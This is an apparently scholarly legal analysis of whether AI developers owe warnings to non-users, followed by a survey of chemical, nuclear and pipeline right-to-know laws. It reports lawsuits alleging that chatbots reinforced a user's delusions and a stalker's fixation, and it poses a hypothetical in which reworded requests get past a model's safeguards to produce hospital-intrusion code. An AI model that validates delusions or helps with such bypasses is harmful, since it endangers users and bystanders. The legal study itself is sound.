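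Even a clearly identified group would have to show that a report would have helped. These plaintiffs mainly complain that OpenAI did not call the police, and calling the police is easier than warning a town. Officers had already dealt with the shooter, so a report might have told them that an existing concern had become more serious. But they might still have taken no effective action in the eight months before the attack. *Thompson* does not help the plaintiffs here because Richardson doubted the value of a warning that the police have no duty to act on.

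OpenAI has moved to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits because it wants them heard in British Columbia, where it says the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). If OpenAI wins this argument, *Tarasoff* will be at most persuasive authority. Even if a California court keeps the cases, it could apply British Columbia's law, so the plaintiffs cannot count on a ruling about the identifiable-victim rule.

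Other suits may produce one. Even before the September filings, NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) had counted more than thirty cases against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. In one of them, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff may be much easier to identify. She is suing over a user who, according to Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), was a stalker whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged. Her claims include negligent and strict-liability failure to warn. If the conversations identified her as his target, her position is nearly the same as Tatiana's, except that the defendant is a chatbot company instead of a therapist.

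### Is everyone an identifiable class?

When an account is flagged, the developer at least knows who might be dangerous. With a catastrophic risk, the developer may be unable to identify either the attacker or the victims, or may know only that anyone could be a victim.

On one view, "everyone" is the least identifiable class. The identifiable victim in *Tarasoff* was a woman in far more danger than the people around her, and a warning would have told her something about her own situation. Richardson thought such warnings worked because they went to particular people about a particular threat. If an engineered pathogen could infect anyone, a reader could not learn from a public warning that she is in more danger than her neighbours, and she may have no useful way to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Martinez v. California* (1980), a constitutional case about a parolee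 who killed a 15-year-old girl. According to a case summary in the Alaska Legislature's files, one ground for the decision was that the parole board did not know she faced any special danger, "as distinguished from the public at large". Maryland's rejection of a duty to warn the human race rests on a related fear of unlimited claims.

The opposite view is that a developer that learns of a plan to start a pandemic knows who is in danger, because everyone is, whereas Alameda County did not know which child James would attack. Richardson's worry about volume is also weaker here, since there are only a few frontier AI developers and, one hopes, very few such plans. It also seems perverse for a duty that protects one threatened person to disappear when a million people are threatened.

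The second argument is right that a large class can still be a known one, but it leaves out half of Richardson's test, which asks whether the group can be *effectively* warned. Suppose a user threatens to poison a city's reservoir. A million people may drink from it, but each of them can stop, so a warning would be worth giving. People facing a possible pandemic have far fewer options, at least until health officials know what the pathogen is and where it has appeared. A claimant should therefore focus less on proving that the developer knew who was at risk and more on showing what those people could have done if warned.

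A developer may still have to warn the authorities when a public warning would be useless. In Tobriner's example of a plot against the President, the therapist warns the authorities. A developer whose user asks for help in growing a dangerous pathogen is in a similar position, because an agency can investigate the user without knowing who the victims would be. In California, *Thompson* is an obstacle to a claim that the developer should have called the authorities, since Richardson would not require a warning even to the police without an identifiable victim. In Washington, a claimant could argue that reasonable care required the developer to call.

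The table estimates a claimant's chances of meeting each state's test for who is protected. It assumes that a court has found a special relationship between the developer and the user, though no court is certain to find one.

| What the developer knows | *Thompson* (California) | *Maas* (Pennsylvania) | *Volk* (Washington) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User threatens a named person | Strong | Strong | Strong |
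| User threatens a named school | Arguable | Good | Strong |
| User plans a shooting at an unknown place | Weak | Weak | Good |
| User seeks help with a pathogen | Weak | Weak | Arguable |

If testing shows that a model could help with a weapon, but no particular user has aroused suspicion, *Tarasoff* is of little use to a claimant, because the developer has no special relationship with an attacker it doesn't know about.

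A loss of control is different because there may be no attacker. Section 315 concerns the conduct of a third person, and a court would probably regard a model as the developer's own product. In that case, the developer could not rely on the rule that nobody has to control other people, and the claimant would not need the special-relationship exception, the source of the identifiable-victim requirement. She would instead have to argue that the developer owed her ordinary care because it had created the danger. The developer would reply that this duty, too, would extend to everyone.

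## Building a non-user's claim against an AI developer

Even if a court recognised such a duty, the non-user would still have to show that the developer's warnings were inadequate and that a better one would have prevented her injury. In a strict liability claim, she would also have to show that what the developer supplied was a product. A hypothetical case shows where the claim is likely to fail.

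> **The hospital hypothetical.** In March, a developer releases a frontier model as an online service. Its terms of use ban hacking, and its system card mentions that the model can carry out some steps of a cyberattack. In May, the developer's staff discover that rewording a request bypasses the safeguards, and the model will then write working code to break into an old version of a backup program that many hospitals still run. The developer starts work on a fix but tells nobody outside the company. In July, a criminal with a paid account uses the same trick to lock a hospital's computers for four days. On the second day, an ambulance brings in a woman having a stroke. The staff cannot scan her brain, so they send her to another hospital 50 minutes away, and she permanently loses the use of her right arm. She has never used the model, and she sues the developer for failure to warn.

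She could also sue the criminal, but the police may never find him. The hospital may be partly to blame for running old software.

### Is the model a product?

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way, but services do not. A model that customers reach through a website could be classed as either a product or a service.

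In the real suits that most resemble the hypothetical, survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told a federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. Some plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

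Another Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is more encouraging for plaintiffs. It concerned a teenager who killed himself after using the company's chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says the judge treated the app as a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the app is one. Both are partly right, because she treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not the ideas it expressed, and decided only whether the suit could continue. The parties later settled.

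The patient should therefore be careful how she describes the danger, because if she complains that the model supplied harmful information, the developer can call that information an idea or a form of expression. A complaint that nobody disclosed how easily the safeguards failed is instead about how the service works.

She should also plead negligence, in case the court decides the model is not a product. In the California suits accusing social media companies of harming young users, a judge dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim continue, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) records. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

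### Duty to this patient

Foreseeability is the consideration in *Farrar* that most favours the patient. In the Florida State litigation, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The developer in the hypothetical also knew nothing about the particular criminal in its case, but its staff had watched the model write the code in May and knew that hospitals ran the program.

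The non-user's lack of any relationship with the developer is a bigger problem. Most bystanders who won their cases relied on a failure to warn the user, but here the user is the criminal. Telling him that the model can break into hospitals would suggest the crime to him rather than prevent it.

The hospital is a much better recipient for a warning. *Ramsey* let manufacturers rely on an employer that had a legal duty to act on their warnings, and a hospital has a duty to care for its patients. But the employer in *Ramsey* used the manufacturers' products, and this hospital bought nothing from the developer, so the patient would need a court to extend the rule to an outsider that the developer could easily have contacted.

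The developer would also argue that it has no duty to control criminals. The non-user could reply that the developer created part of the danger by supplying the tool, so this is misfeasance rather than a failure to rescue. Her prospects are poor in Maryland and Georgia and considerably better in Delaware.

### The warnings the developer gave

The ban on hacking in the terms of use is an instruction to customers and gave the hospital no information about the danger. The sentence in the system card described the danger but was too vague to act on, because hospitals already knew that criminals attack computers.

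Even so, the card may have been adequate in March, because § 2(c) covers only foreseeable risks and the developer did not learn about the backup program until May. The patient's best argument is therefore that the developer gave no warning after it learned of the program.

She should write out the missing warning, as Henderson and Twerski would require. It could be a private message to hospital security staff: *Update the old version of this backup program now, or disconnect it from the internet. Attackers with little skill can break into it.* The message would give criminals little help even if it leaked, because it does not mention the model or how to get past its safeguards. A public announcement that the safeguards fail when a user rewords a request might cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

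### What the developer learned after release

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) covers dangers that a seller discovers after the sale. The seller is liable for harm "to persons or property" caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if all of these are true:

- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
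- it can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk;
- it can effectively communicate a warning to them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The wording of § 10 is unusually helpful to a non-user. The second and third conditions concern "those to whom a warning might be provided", who need not be users, and the seller is liable for harm to *persons*, who need not be the people it should have warned. Read literally, § 10 would let the patient sue over the developer's failure to warn the hospital. A claimant should quote the Restatement itself, because secondary sources can obscure this. For example, LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, which summarizes the case where Iowa's highest court adopted the test, states the second condition as whether *users* could be identified.

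The developer plainly meets the first condition in the hypothetical, since its staff had tested the attack. The other conditions depend on whom it might have warned:

| Condition | Patients | Hospitals | Maker of the backup program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer identify them? | No | Yes, from public lists | Yes |
| Are they unaware of the risk? | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Can a warning reach them? | Only through general publicity | Mostly | Yes |
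| Can they act on it? | Hardly | Yes, by updating or disconnecting the program | Yes, by pressing customers to update |
| Does the risk justify the burden? | Probably not | Probably | Almost certainly |

The developer's best argument is that the hospital already knew part of the danger. The hospital probably knew that its software was out of date, and the developer will say that one more reminder would have added nothing. The patient can answer that the hospital did not know how easy the attack had become, and that knowing this might have made the update urgent.

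Some states do not recognise a duty to warn after the sale. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ordered briefing before trial on whether New Hampshire would adopt § 10. Manufacturers dislike the duty because it has no obvious end. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes Henderson and Twerski calling it a "monster duty". The worry is greatest for a company that sold thousands of machines decades ago and has lost track of them. An AI developer still runs the service, so it can keep testing the model and repair or withdraw it.

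The patient may not need § 10. If a court treats each new subscription or session as a fresh distribution, the developer was still distributing the model in July, knowing what it had learned in May, and § 2(c) applies. She should plead both sections and also argue that the developer was careless to keep the model available while it worked on the fix, since a pause would have protected her without anyone having to read a warning.

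### The criminal's act

The developer will argue that the criminal caused the injury. On the facts, it will argue that he would have succeeded without the model, perhaps with code from the internet. The patient would need his chat logs and an expert to show what the model added. If he was already a skilled hacker, she may lose on this point.

The developer's legal argument is that a deliberate crime breaks the causal chain between a company's carelessness and the harm. OpenAI has argued in the Florida State suits that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field. American courts often reject such arguments when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. That rule, stated in Section 449 of the Restatement (Second), fits a missing warning well. The warning was meant to help hospitals keep intruders out, so an intruder's arrival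 can hardly excuse the failure to give it. However, the rule does not establish a duty, and a judge who dislikes the claim can still reject it for lack of one.

### What the patient and the hospital would have done

The patient could have done very little, because she could not control when she had a stroke and the ambulance crew chose the hospital. Her claim therefore depends on the hospital.

Suppose that the evidence supports these invented estimates:

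- There is an 80% chance that the hospital's staff would have read the warning.
- If they read it, there is a 70% chance that they would have updated the program by July.
- If they updated it, there is a 90% chance that the update would have kept this criminal out.
- If the computers had been working, there is an 80% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the use of her arm.

Each step is likely, but the chance that all four would have happened is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 40%. She has to show that a warning would *probably* have prevented the injury, so on these figures she loses.

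The heeding presumption could reverse the result. If a court presumes that the hospital would have read and followed the warning, only the last two steps remain, and the chance rises to 72%. But the presumption normally concerns the claimant's own behaviour, and the court in *Schatz* refused to extend it to the worker. Without it, the patient needs the hospital's maintenance records. If the hospital usually installed urgent updates within a week, 70% is too low. If it had ignored three earlier notices about the same program, a jury is unlikely to believe that a fourth would have worked. The hospital's witnesses may not be reliable on this, because the patient is also suing the hospital, which gives it a reason to blame the missing warning.

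### The Adams suit

One non-user's claim is already before the courts. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. In December, her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive and Microsoft in California. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him, agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, and never suggested that he see a mental health professional.

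Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports that the warning claim alleges OpenAI failed to warn its *customers* that the chatbot was dangerous. With this claim, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company should have contacted Adams, but causation is harder to prove. Soelberg believed that names on soda cans were threats, and those beliefs might have kept him from heeding a notice that chatbots can reinforce delusions.

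A direct warning to Adams would have been much more useful than one to the stroke patient, because Adams could have moved out or sought help. The estate's complaint also supports this version of the claim, describing her as someone who "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she could not see. She was also easy to identify, since the conversations were about the user's mother. It is less clear what OpenAI should have recognised. According to Collins and colleagues, the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her, and the estate says the company has declined to provide the rest.

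OpenAI's first statement expressed sympathy and did not address the merits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user who killed himself, also sued the company. In that case OpenAI blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. That defence is weaker against Adams, who had not accepted OpenAI's terms or misused its product. OpenAI could still argue that her son's misuse was unforeseeable.

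The 2026 rulings have been procedural. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought ChatGPT cases, including the Adams suit, together in one proceeding. Soelberg's estate has sued in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April to dismiss the case or put it on hold, as OpenAI had asked. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same issue as whether it caused her son's suicide. That reasoning helps a non-user a little, because her claim does not automatically fail when a user's does. The ruling did not decide whether anyone owed Adams a warning.

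The stalking victim suing as Jane Doe may have a stronger warning claim. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged and deactivated the stalker's account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day even though the chats named people he was targeting. She also says she complained to the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If she can prove this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have identified or reached her.

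### Statutes that would change the claim

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal claim against AI developers, but it has not become law. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937* lists it as still in committee in 2026.

The bill would solve some of the patient's problems. It treats AI systems as products, lets "any person" sue without requiring a purchase, and would apply to injuries that happened before it passed.

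Its warning provisions help her much less. They measure a warning's adequacy by what an ordinary *user* knows, and they excuse the developer if the risk was "open and obvious to the user". Most users of a powerful coding model might realise that criminals could hack with it, which could defeat the patient's claim even though neither she nor the hospital knew about the particular danger. She would also have to prove that the developer knew or should have foreseen the risk when the product "left the developer's control". For software that customers download, this would exclude anything the developer learned later, so the bill has no equivalent of § 10. For an online model, she could argue that it never left the developer's control, though the developer might use the same argument against her. The bill allows stronger state protections, so a state's § 10 duty would probably survive.

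Non-users could benefit indirectly from the provision that a product violating an applicable safety statute has inadequate warnings about the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If a court accepted California's SB 53 as such a statute, a developer that failed to publish a required risk assessment could not defend its failure to warn by arguing that users already knew of the risk. The claimant would still have to prove causation.

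Warnings matter less under the European Union's new product liability rules. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and allows any natural person injured by a defective product to claim. In the hypothetical, the patient could sue but the hospital, as a legal person, could not. She would not have to prove that the developer owed her a duty or was careless. She would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, although courts may presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and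 a developer's liability is not reduced merely because a third party, such as the criminal, also contributed to the damage.

Public officials can sometimes sue without an injured person having to prove any of this. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its experimental models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, he alleges that the company tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled consumers and the public. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out. If the claim that OpenAI misled people succeeds, it could discourage developers from falsely reassuring non-users, but it would not require a developer that had said nothing to warn them.

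### What scholars would do about catastrophic harm

The hypothetical has one victim and a hospital that could have acted, but if a model contributed to thousands of deaths, the claims might exceed the developer's assets. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which makes a company liable for harm even if it was careful. He would also let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for the disasters that the developer risked but could never pay for.

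Suppose that a developer's conduct creates $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm that it could not pay for, and $1 billion of expected harm from smaller accidents that it could pay for. If courts added $10 in punitive damages to every dollar of compensation for the smaller accidents, the developer would face expected liability for the full $11 billion before any catastrophe occurred. The stroke patient's case could be one of those smaller accidents. Strict liability would also spare her from proving that anyone should have warned her. The drawback is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, and her award would depend far more on that estimate than on the injury to her arm.

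*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers face substantial liability under existing law, especially if they neglect the industry's best safety practices. It also concludes that it is uncertain how courts would treat harm from other people's misuse. Most of the difficulties in the patient's case fall within that uncertainty.

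The torts scholar Catherine Sharkey favours product liability in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). Drawing on the regulation of medical products, she wants more attention paid to products after they reach the market, with lawsuits helping to reveal their dangers. This fits § 10 well, because a developer that monitors its model closely will find more dangers to warn about. If liability depended only on what a developer actually knew, however, its safest legal strategy would be to stop monitoring. Section 10 reduces that incentive by also covering dangers the seller *should* have known about.

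The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by Mark Geistfeld. Its principles will recommend what the law should be but, like a Restatement, will not bind courts. The project could help non-users a lot by stating plainly whether a developer must consider them when it decides whom to warn. Geistfeld's proposed consumer-expectations approach would not settle this. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raine family's similar argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Someone who was never a customer needs a different test, and § 10 comes closer to providing one because it depends on who could have used the warning.

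## Choosing a channel: laws that warn the neighbours of industrial hazards

A judge who applies § 10 of the Third Restatement decides after an injury whom the seller should have warned. A legislature can decide this before any accident happens, for example by ordering a company to inform everyone within ten miles. Legislatures and regulators have set such requirements for chemical plants, nuclear reactors and pipelines, often after a disaster. Some require that the information go to a public body, some that it be published for people who look for it, and some that it be delivered directly to the neighbours.

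### Bhopal and the 1986 Act

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Many residents woke up choking and ran without knowing what the gas was or which direction was safe. The disaster led many in Congress to support a law on chemical accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*.

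That law, passed in 1986, is the leading American example of a community right-to-know law, a statute that makes hazardous facilities inform the people living near them or the public. It requires each state to appoint an emergency response commission. The commission divides the state into planning districts and names a local emergency planning committee for each, with members such as firefighters and health officials, as EPA's *Summary of the Emergency Planning & Community Right-to-Know Act* explains. (The EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency.)

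A facility must notify the commission and the committee if it holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance, such as 100 pounds of chlorine. The committee must write an emergency plan and review it every year. Facilities also send a yearly inventory of their hazardous chemicals to the commission, the committee and the fire department. Residents can ask to see the plans and inventories, but nobody has to send them copies.

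If a facility releases more than a reportable quantity, which for chlorine is 10 pounds, it must immediately notify the commission and the committee for any area the release is likely to affect. The facility must name the chemical, estimate the amount released, and describe the known health risks and precautions, including evacuation. Officials then decide how to alert residents, who may have only minutes to act. A written follow-up to the notice comes later.

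As in *Ramsey*, the arrangement works only if the intermediary has a legal duty to act, and the 1986 Act gives the committees a duty to plan.

A legal duty does not guarantee that anyone carries it out. A 2023 survey the EPA cites in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, nearly a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status. Facilities pay for their own filings, but the Act gave the committees no dedicated budget, which is probably one reason so many have lapsed.

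The Act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers routine pollution as well as accidents. Companies with ten or more employees that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must report each year how much they released into air, land and water. The reports include releases that a permit allows, according to the encyclopedia entry *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (1986)*. The EPA publishes the figures in a searchable public database.

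A resident can use the inventory to compare factories, complain to one of them or campaign for stricter limits, but not to decide what immediate precautions to take. It therefore mainly informs a collective choice. Researchers have studied whether it also led companies to pollute less.

### A worst-case calculation for one chlorine container

Under the 1986 Act, committees learned what chemicals were nearby, but not how far a chemical cloud might travel. The EPA's Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996 and now covers more than 11,000 facilities, requires operators to work out that distance.

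Suppose a water-treatment plant stores three one-ton containers of chlorine together. That is 6,000 pounds, well above the 2,500 pounds at which the programme applies to chlorine. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), written for warehouses, sets out the main assumptions. For this plant the calculation has five steps:

1. Take the largest single container, which holds 2,000 pounds. The other two do not count.
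2. Assume that all the chlorine escapes at ground level in ten minutes, or 200 pounds a minute. The operator cannot assume that sprinklers or remotely operated valves will work.
3. Assume weather that disperses the gas slowly, with very stable air and a wind of only 1.5 metres per second.
4. Find the distance at which the concentration falls to the official limit. Hall and Johnson (2020), in *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling*, give the limit for chlorine as 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about 3 parts per million. The EPA's own software puts the distance at 3 miles for a one-ton release, according to a table in Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a blog.
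5. Draw a circle with that radius and estimate how many people live inside it. The area is π × 3², or about 28 square miles. If an average of 1,000 people live in each square mile (an invented figure), the circle contains about 28,000 people.

The official limit is a concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm, or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves. People just inside the circle would therefore usually survive. The cloud would also travel mainly in one direction. If it covered a twelfth of the circle, it would reach about 2,400 people.

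The operator does not have to say how likely the accident is or what might cause it. This makes the calculation easier to check, because an operator cannot shrink the circle by claiming that the tank is very safe. But residents learn only how bad an accident could be, not whether it is likely enough to worry about.

At the assumed wind speed of 1.5 metres per second, people three miles from the plant would have roughly 54 minutes before the gas reached them, but people half a mile away would have only about 9. Those who live close by may not have time to look up what to do, so they need the advice before an accident happens.

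The circle grows quickly with the size of the container. The distances below come from the same table of EPA results, and the population figures use the same invented density.

| Chlorine released | Pounds per minute | Distance (miles) | Area (square miles) | People inside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 pounds | 15 | 0.8 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 ton | 200 | 3 | 28 | 28,000 |
| 17 tons | 3,400 | 11 | 380 | 380,000 |
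| 90 tons | 18,000 | Over 25 | Over 1,900 | Over 1.9 million |

These distances look more exact than they are. Chemical Facility Security News compares two editions of an industry guide to chlorine releases. In the older edition, gas from a one-ton release falls to 3 parts per million after 35,376 feet, and in the newer one after 988 feet. At 1,000 people per square mile, the older distance puts about 141,000 people inside the circle and the newer one about 110. The EPA's figure lies between them. A regulator who requires a warning zone therefore has to specify the method for calculating it as well as the hazard, or companies will choose the method that gives the smallest zone.

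The circle also affects the operator's other duties. A process qualifies for the programme's lightest requirements only if its worst-case circle contains no homes, schools or other public places and the process has had no accident with effects beyond the site in the past five years. This gives companies a reason to store less chlorine in each container, even if no neighbour ever reads the plan.

### The worst cases move to reading rooms

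Facilities had to file their first plans by 21 June 1999. The EPA had intended to put them on the internet, but security officials feared that terrorists would use the worst-case sections to choose targets. On 5 August, President Clinton signed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It initially barred officials from releasing those sections to the public, according to EPA and FBI's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Facilities that had filed plans also had to hold a public meeting by 5 February 2000, as FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* reported at the time.

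In August 2000, the EPA and the Justice Department replaced the prohibition with limited access. The government opened 55 reading rooms in federal buildings, where people could read the worst-case information on paper. Each year, a visitor can ask about up to ten facilities anywhere in the country, plus every facility whose worst-case zone reaches the planning district where they live or work. Facilities may still publish their own information.

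The arrangement protects the data but makes it hard for residents to see. EPA admits that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally not near the communities at risk. A resident must also suspect a danger before travelling to read about it, so the system works worst for residents who are unaware of the danger, who most need a warning.

A neighbour, however, needs to know whether her home is inside a circle and what to do if the siren sounds, while a terrorist choosing a target needs to know which circles contain the most people. The Justice Department's 2000 study emphasised this kind of comparison, finding that already public data became more useful to criminals once somebody had assembled it. A letter to each household inside a circle would have told the neighbours what they needed to know without giving anyone a national list.

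A frontier AI developer could make the same separation, as in the private message to the hospital in the earlier hypothetical.

### A disclosure rule that keeps changing

The 1999 restriction covers only the worst-case analysis. The EPA has changed its mind repeatedly about how residents should get the rest of a facility's safety information:

- In 2017, it required facilities to give specified chemical hazard information within 45 days to any member of the public who asked.
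- In 2019, it withdrew this requirement, saying that it had given too little weight to terrorism.
- In 2024, it restored the duty, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the facility.
- In February 2026, it proposed to abolish the duty again and publish some of the information on an EPA website.

The 2024 rule is still in force, but facilities do not have to start answering requests until 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The proposed reversal drew about 31,000 comments. In August 2026, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported that the EPA was still reviewing the proposal and expected to issue a final rule late that year. Facilities should therefore prepare to comply with the 2024 rule unless a final rule replaces it.

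The EPA chose six miles because 90% of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are no longer than that. But the limit excludes some people whom a release from the largest tanks could reach. In the chlorine table, a 17-ton release has a worst-case distance of 11 miles. About 70% of the area within that distance is more than six miles from the facility, and people there could not demand information on the basis of where they live. A limit equal to each facility's own worst-case distance would match the danger better, although it would reveal that distance.

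There is little evidence either way on whether publishing hazard information aids terrorism. In 2024, the EPA cited two studies finding that available information had not contributed to intentional attacks. The most sensitive data was hard to obtain for much of the period since 1999, so a lack of attacks does not show that full publication would be safe. It does suggest that the less sensitive information has done little harm. In its 2026 proposal, the EPA itself cites the Toxics Release Inventory as proof that a public database need not increase security risks.

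Under the proposal, the website would list each facility's chemicals, accident history, emergency arrangements and local committee. It would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to provide information in several languages. The EPA would refer people who want more information to their local committee, which may no longer be active.

The disclosure duties cost 11,000 facilities an estimated $12.7 million a year, or about $1,150 each. That total is only about 5% of what the EPA expects its whole proposal to save. The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* quotes opponents who want to keep the 2024 protections, and gives an estimate that 177 million Americans live in the danger zones of such facilities. An industry representative replied at a hearing that her association's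 members had reported a record low number of unplanned chemical releases in 2024.

A searchable website is cheaper and more uniform than answering thousands of separate requests, but residents still have to look for it. The rules for nuclear plants, pipelines and large European chemical sites put more of the work of informing residents on the company or the government.

### Warnings that come to the door

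After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a large reactor. Every year, residents must receive basic information, often in a booklet or calendar, on how officials would alert them, which protective actions the plan includes, how radiation affects people, and which local stations would broadcast instructions. Signs and similar measures inform visitors. The plant's operator usually pays, and state and local authorities help write the advice.

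People can prepare to stay indoors or leave by a planned route. In some states they can also get potassium iodide tablets, which fill the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine. The tablets protect only the thyroid, and people have to take them shortly before or soon after exposure. The Commission requires planners to consider potassium iodide and has offered states free supplies, but each state decides whether to provide it.

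The operator can send the booklet to every address in the zone without knowing the residents' names, jobs or connection to the plant. A legislature can therefore avoid the difficulty that troubled Judge Wilner in *Farrar*, as long as the hazard stays in one place.

A pipeline has a long, narrow danger zone. Federal rules on gas pipeline maintenance estimate its radius in feet as

> **r = 0.69 × √(pressure × diameter²)**

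with pressure in pounds per square inch and diameter in inches. For a 30-inch pipe at 1,000 pounds per square inch, the radius is about 655 feet. This formula governs safety inspections, not public notices, but it shows why a pipeline company may need to reach the homes along a route and not a whole county.

The notices, which the operator pays for, come under a separate rule, 49 CFR 192.616. It requires gas pipeline operators to educate the public, local officials and people who dig about the dangers of a leak, how to recognise one, what to do and how to report it. They must also tell affected residents, businesses, schools and municipalities where the pipeline is. If many people in the area do not understand English, the operator must also use other languages. The industry standard that regulators adopted in 2005 sets a baseline of one message every two years for residents along major gas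 pipelines.

A resident who smells gas can leave on foot, avoid anything that might cause a spark, and call for help from a safe distance. He can also prevent an accident by asking utilities to mark their underground lines before he digs a post hole. Unusually for a hazard to non-users, the person at risk may also be the person about to cause the leak. A warning is therefore valuable even when an explosion is unlikely, because each recipient can reduce the danger to everyone nearby.

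Europe's rules take their name from Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Officials began evacuating people only about two weeks later. Article 14 of the Seveso III Directive, adopted in 2012, requires basic information about covered sites to be permanently available to the public, including online. For the most hazardous group of sites, member states must also ensure that everyone likely to be affected by a major accident receives clear advice on safety measures and what to do, "without having to request it". This advice must also go to schools, hospitals and other public places, be sent at least every five years, and be updated when necessary.

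The directive lets each country decide who sends the advice and who pays. Germany puts the duty on the plant's operator. The main things a resident can do are learn the alarm signal, go indoors, close the windows and follow official instructions. Seveso gives neighbours much more help than the American chemical rules do, but it covers only larger stores of chlorine. Chlorine alone puts a site in the most hazardous group at 25 tonnes, whereas the American programme starts at 2,500 pounds, a little over one tonne.

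California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, covers harm that develops more slowly. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing anyone to a listed chemical that causes cancer or reproductive harm. No warning is required if the exposure is low enough, which for most carcinogens means it would cause no more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

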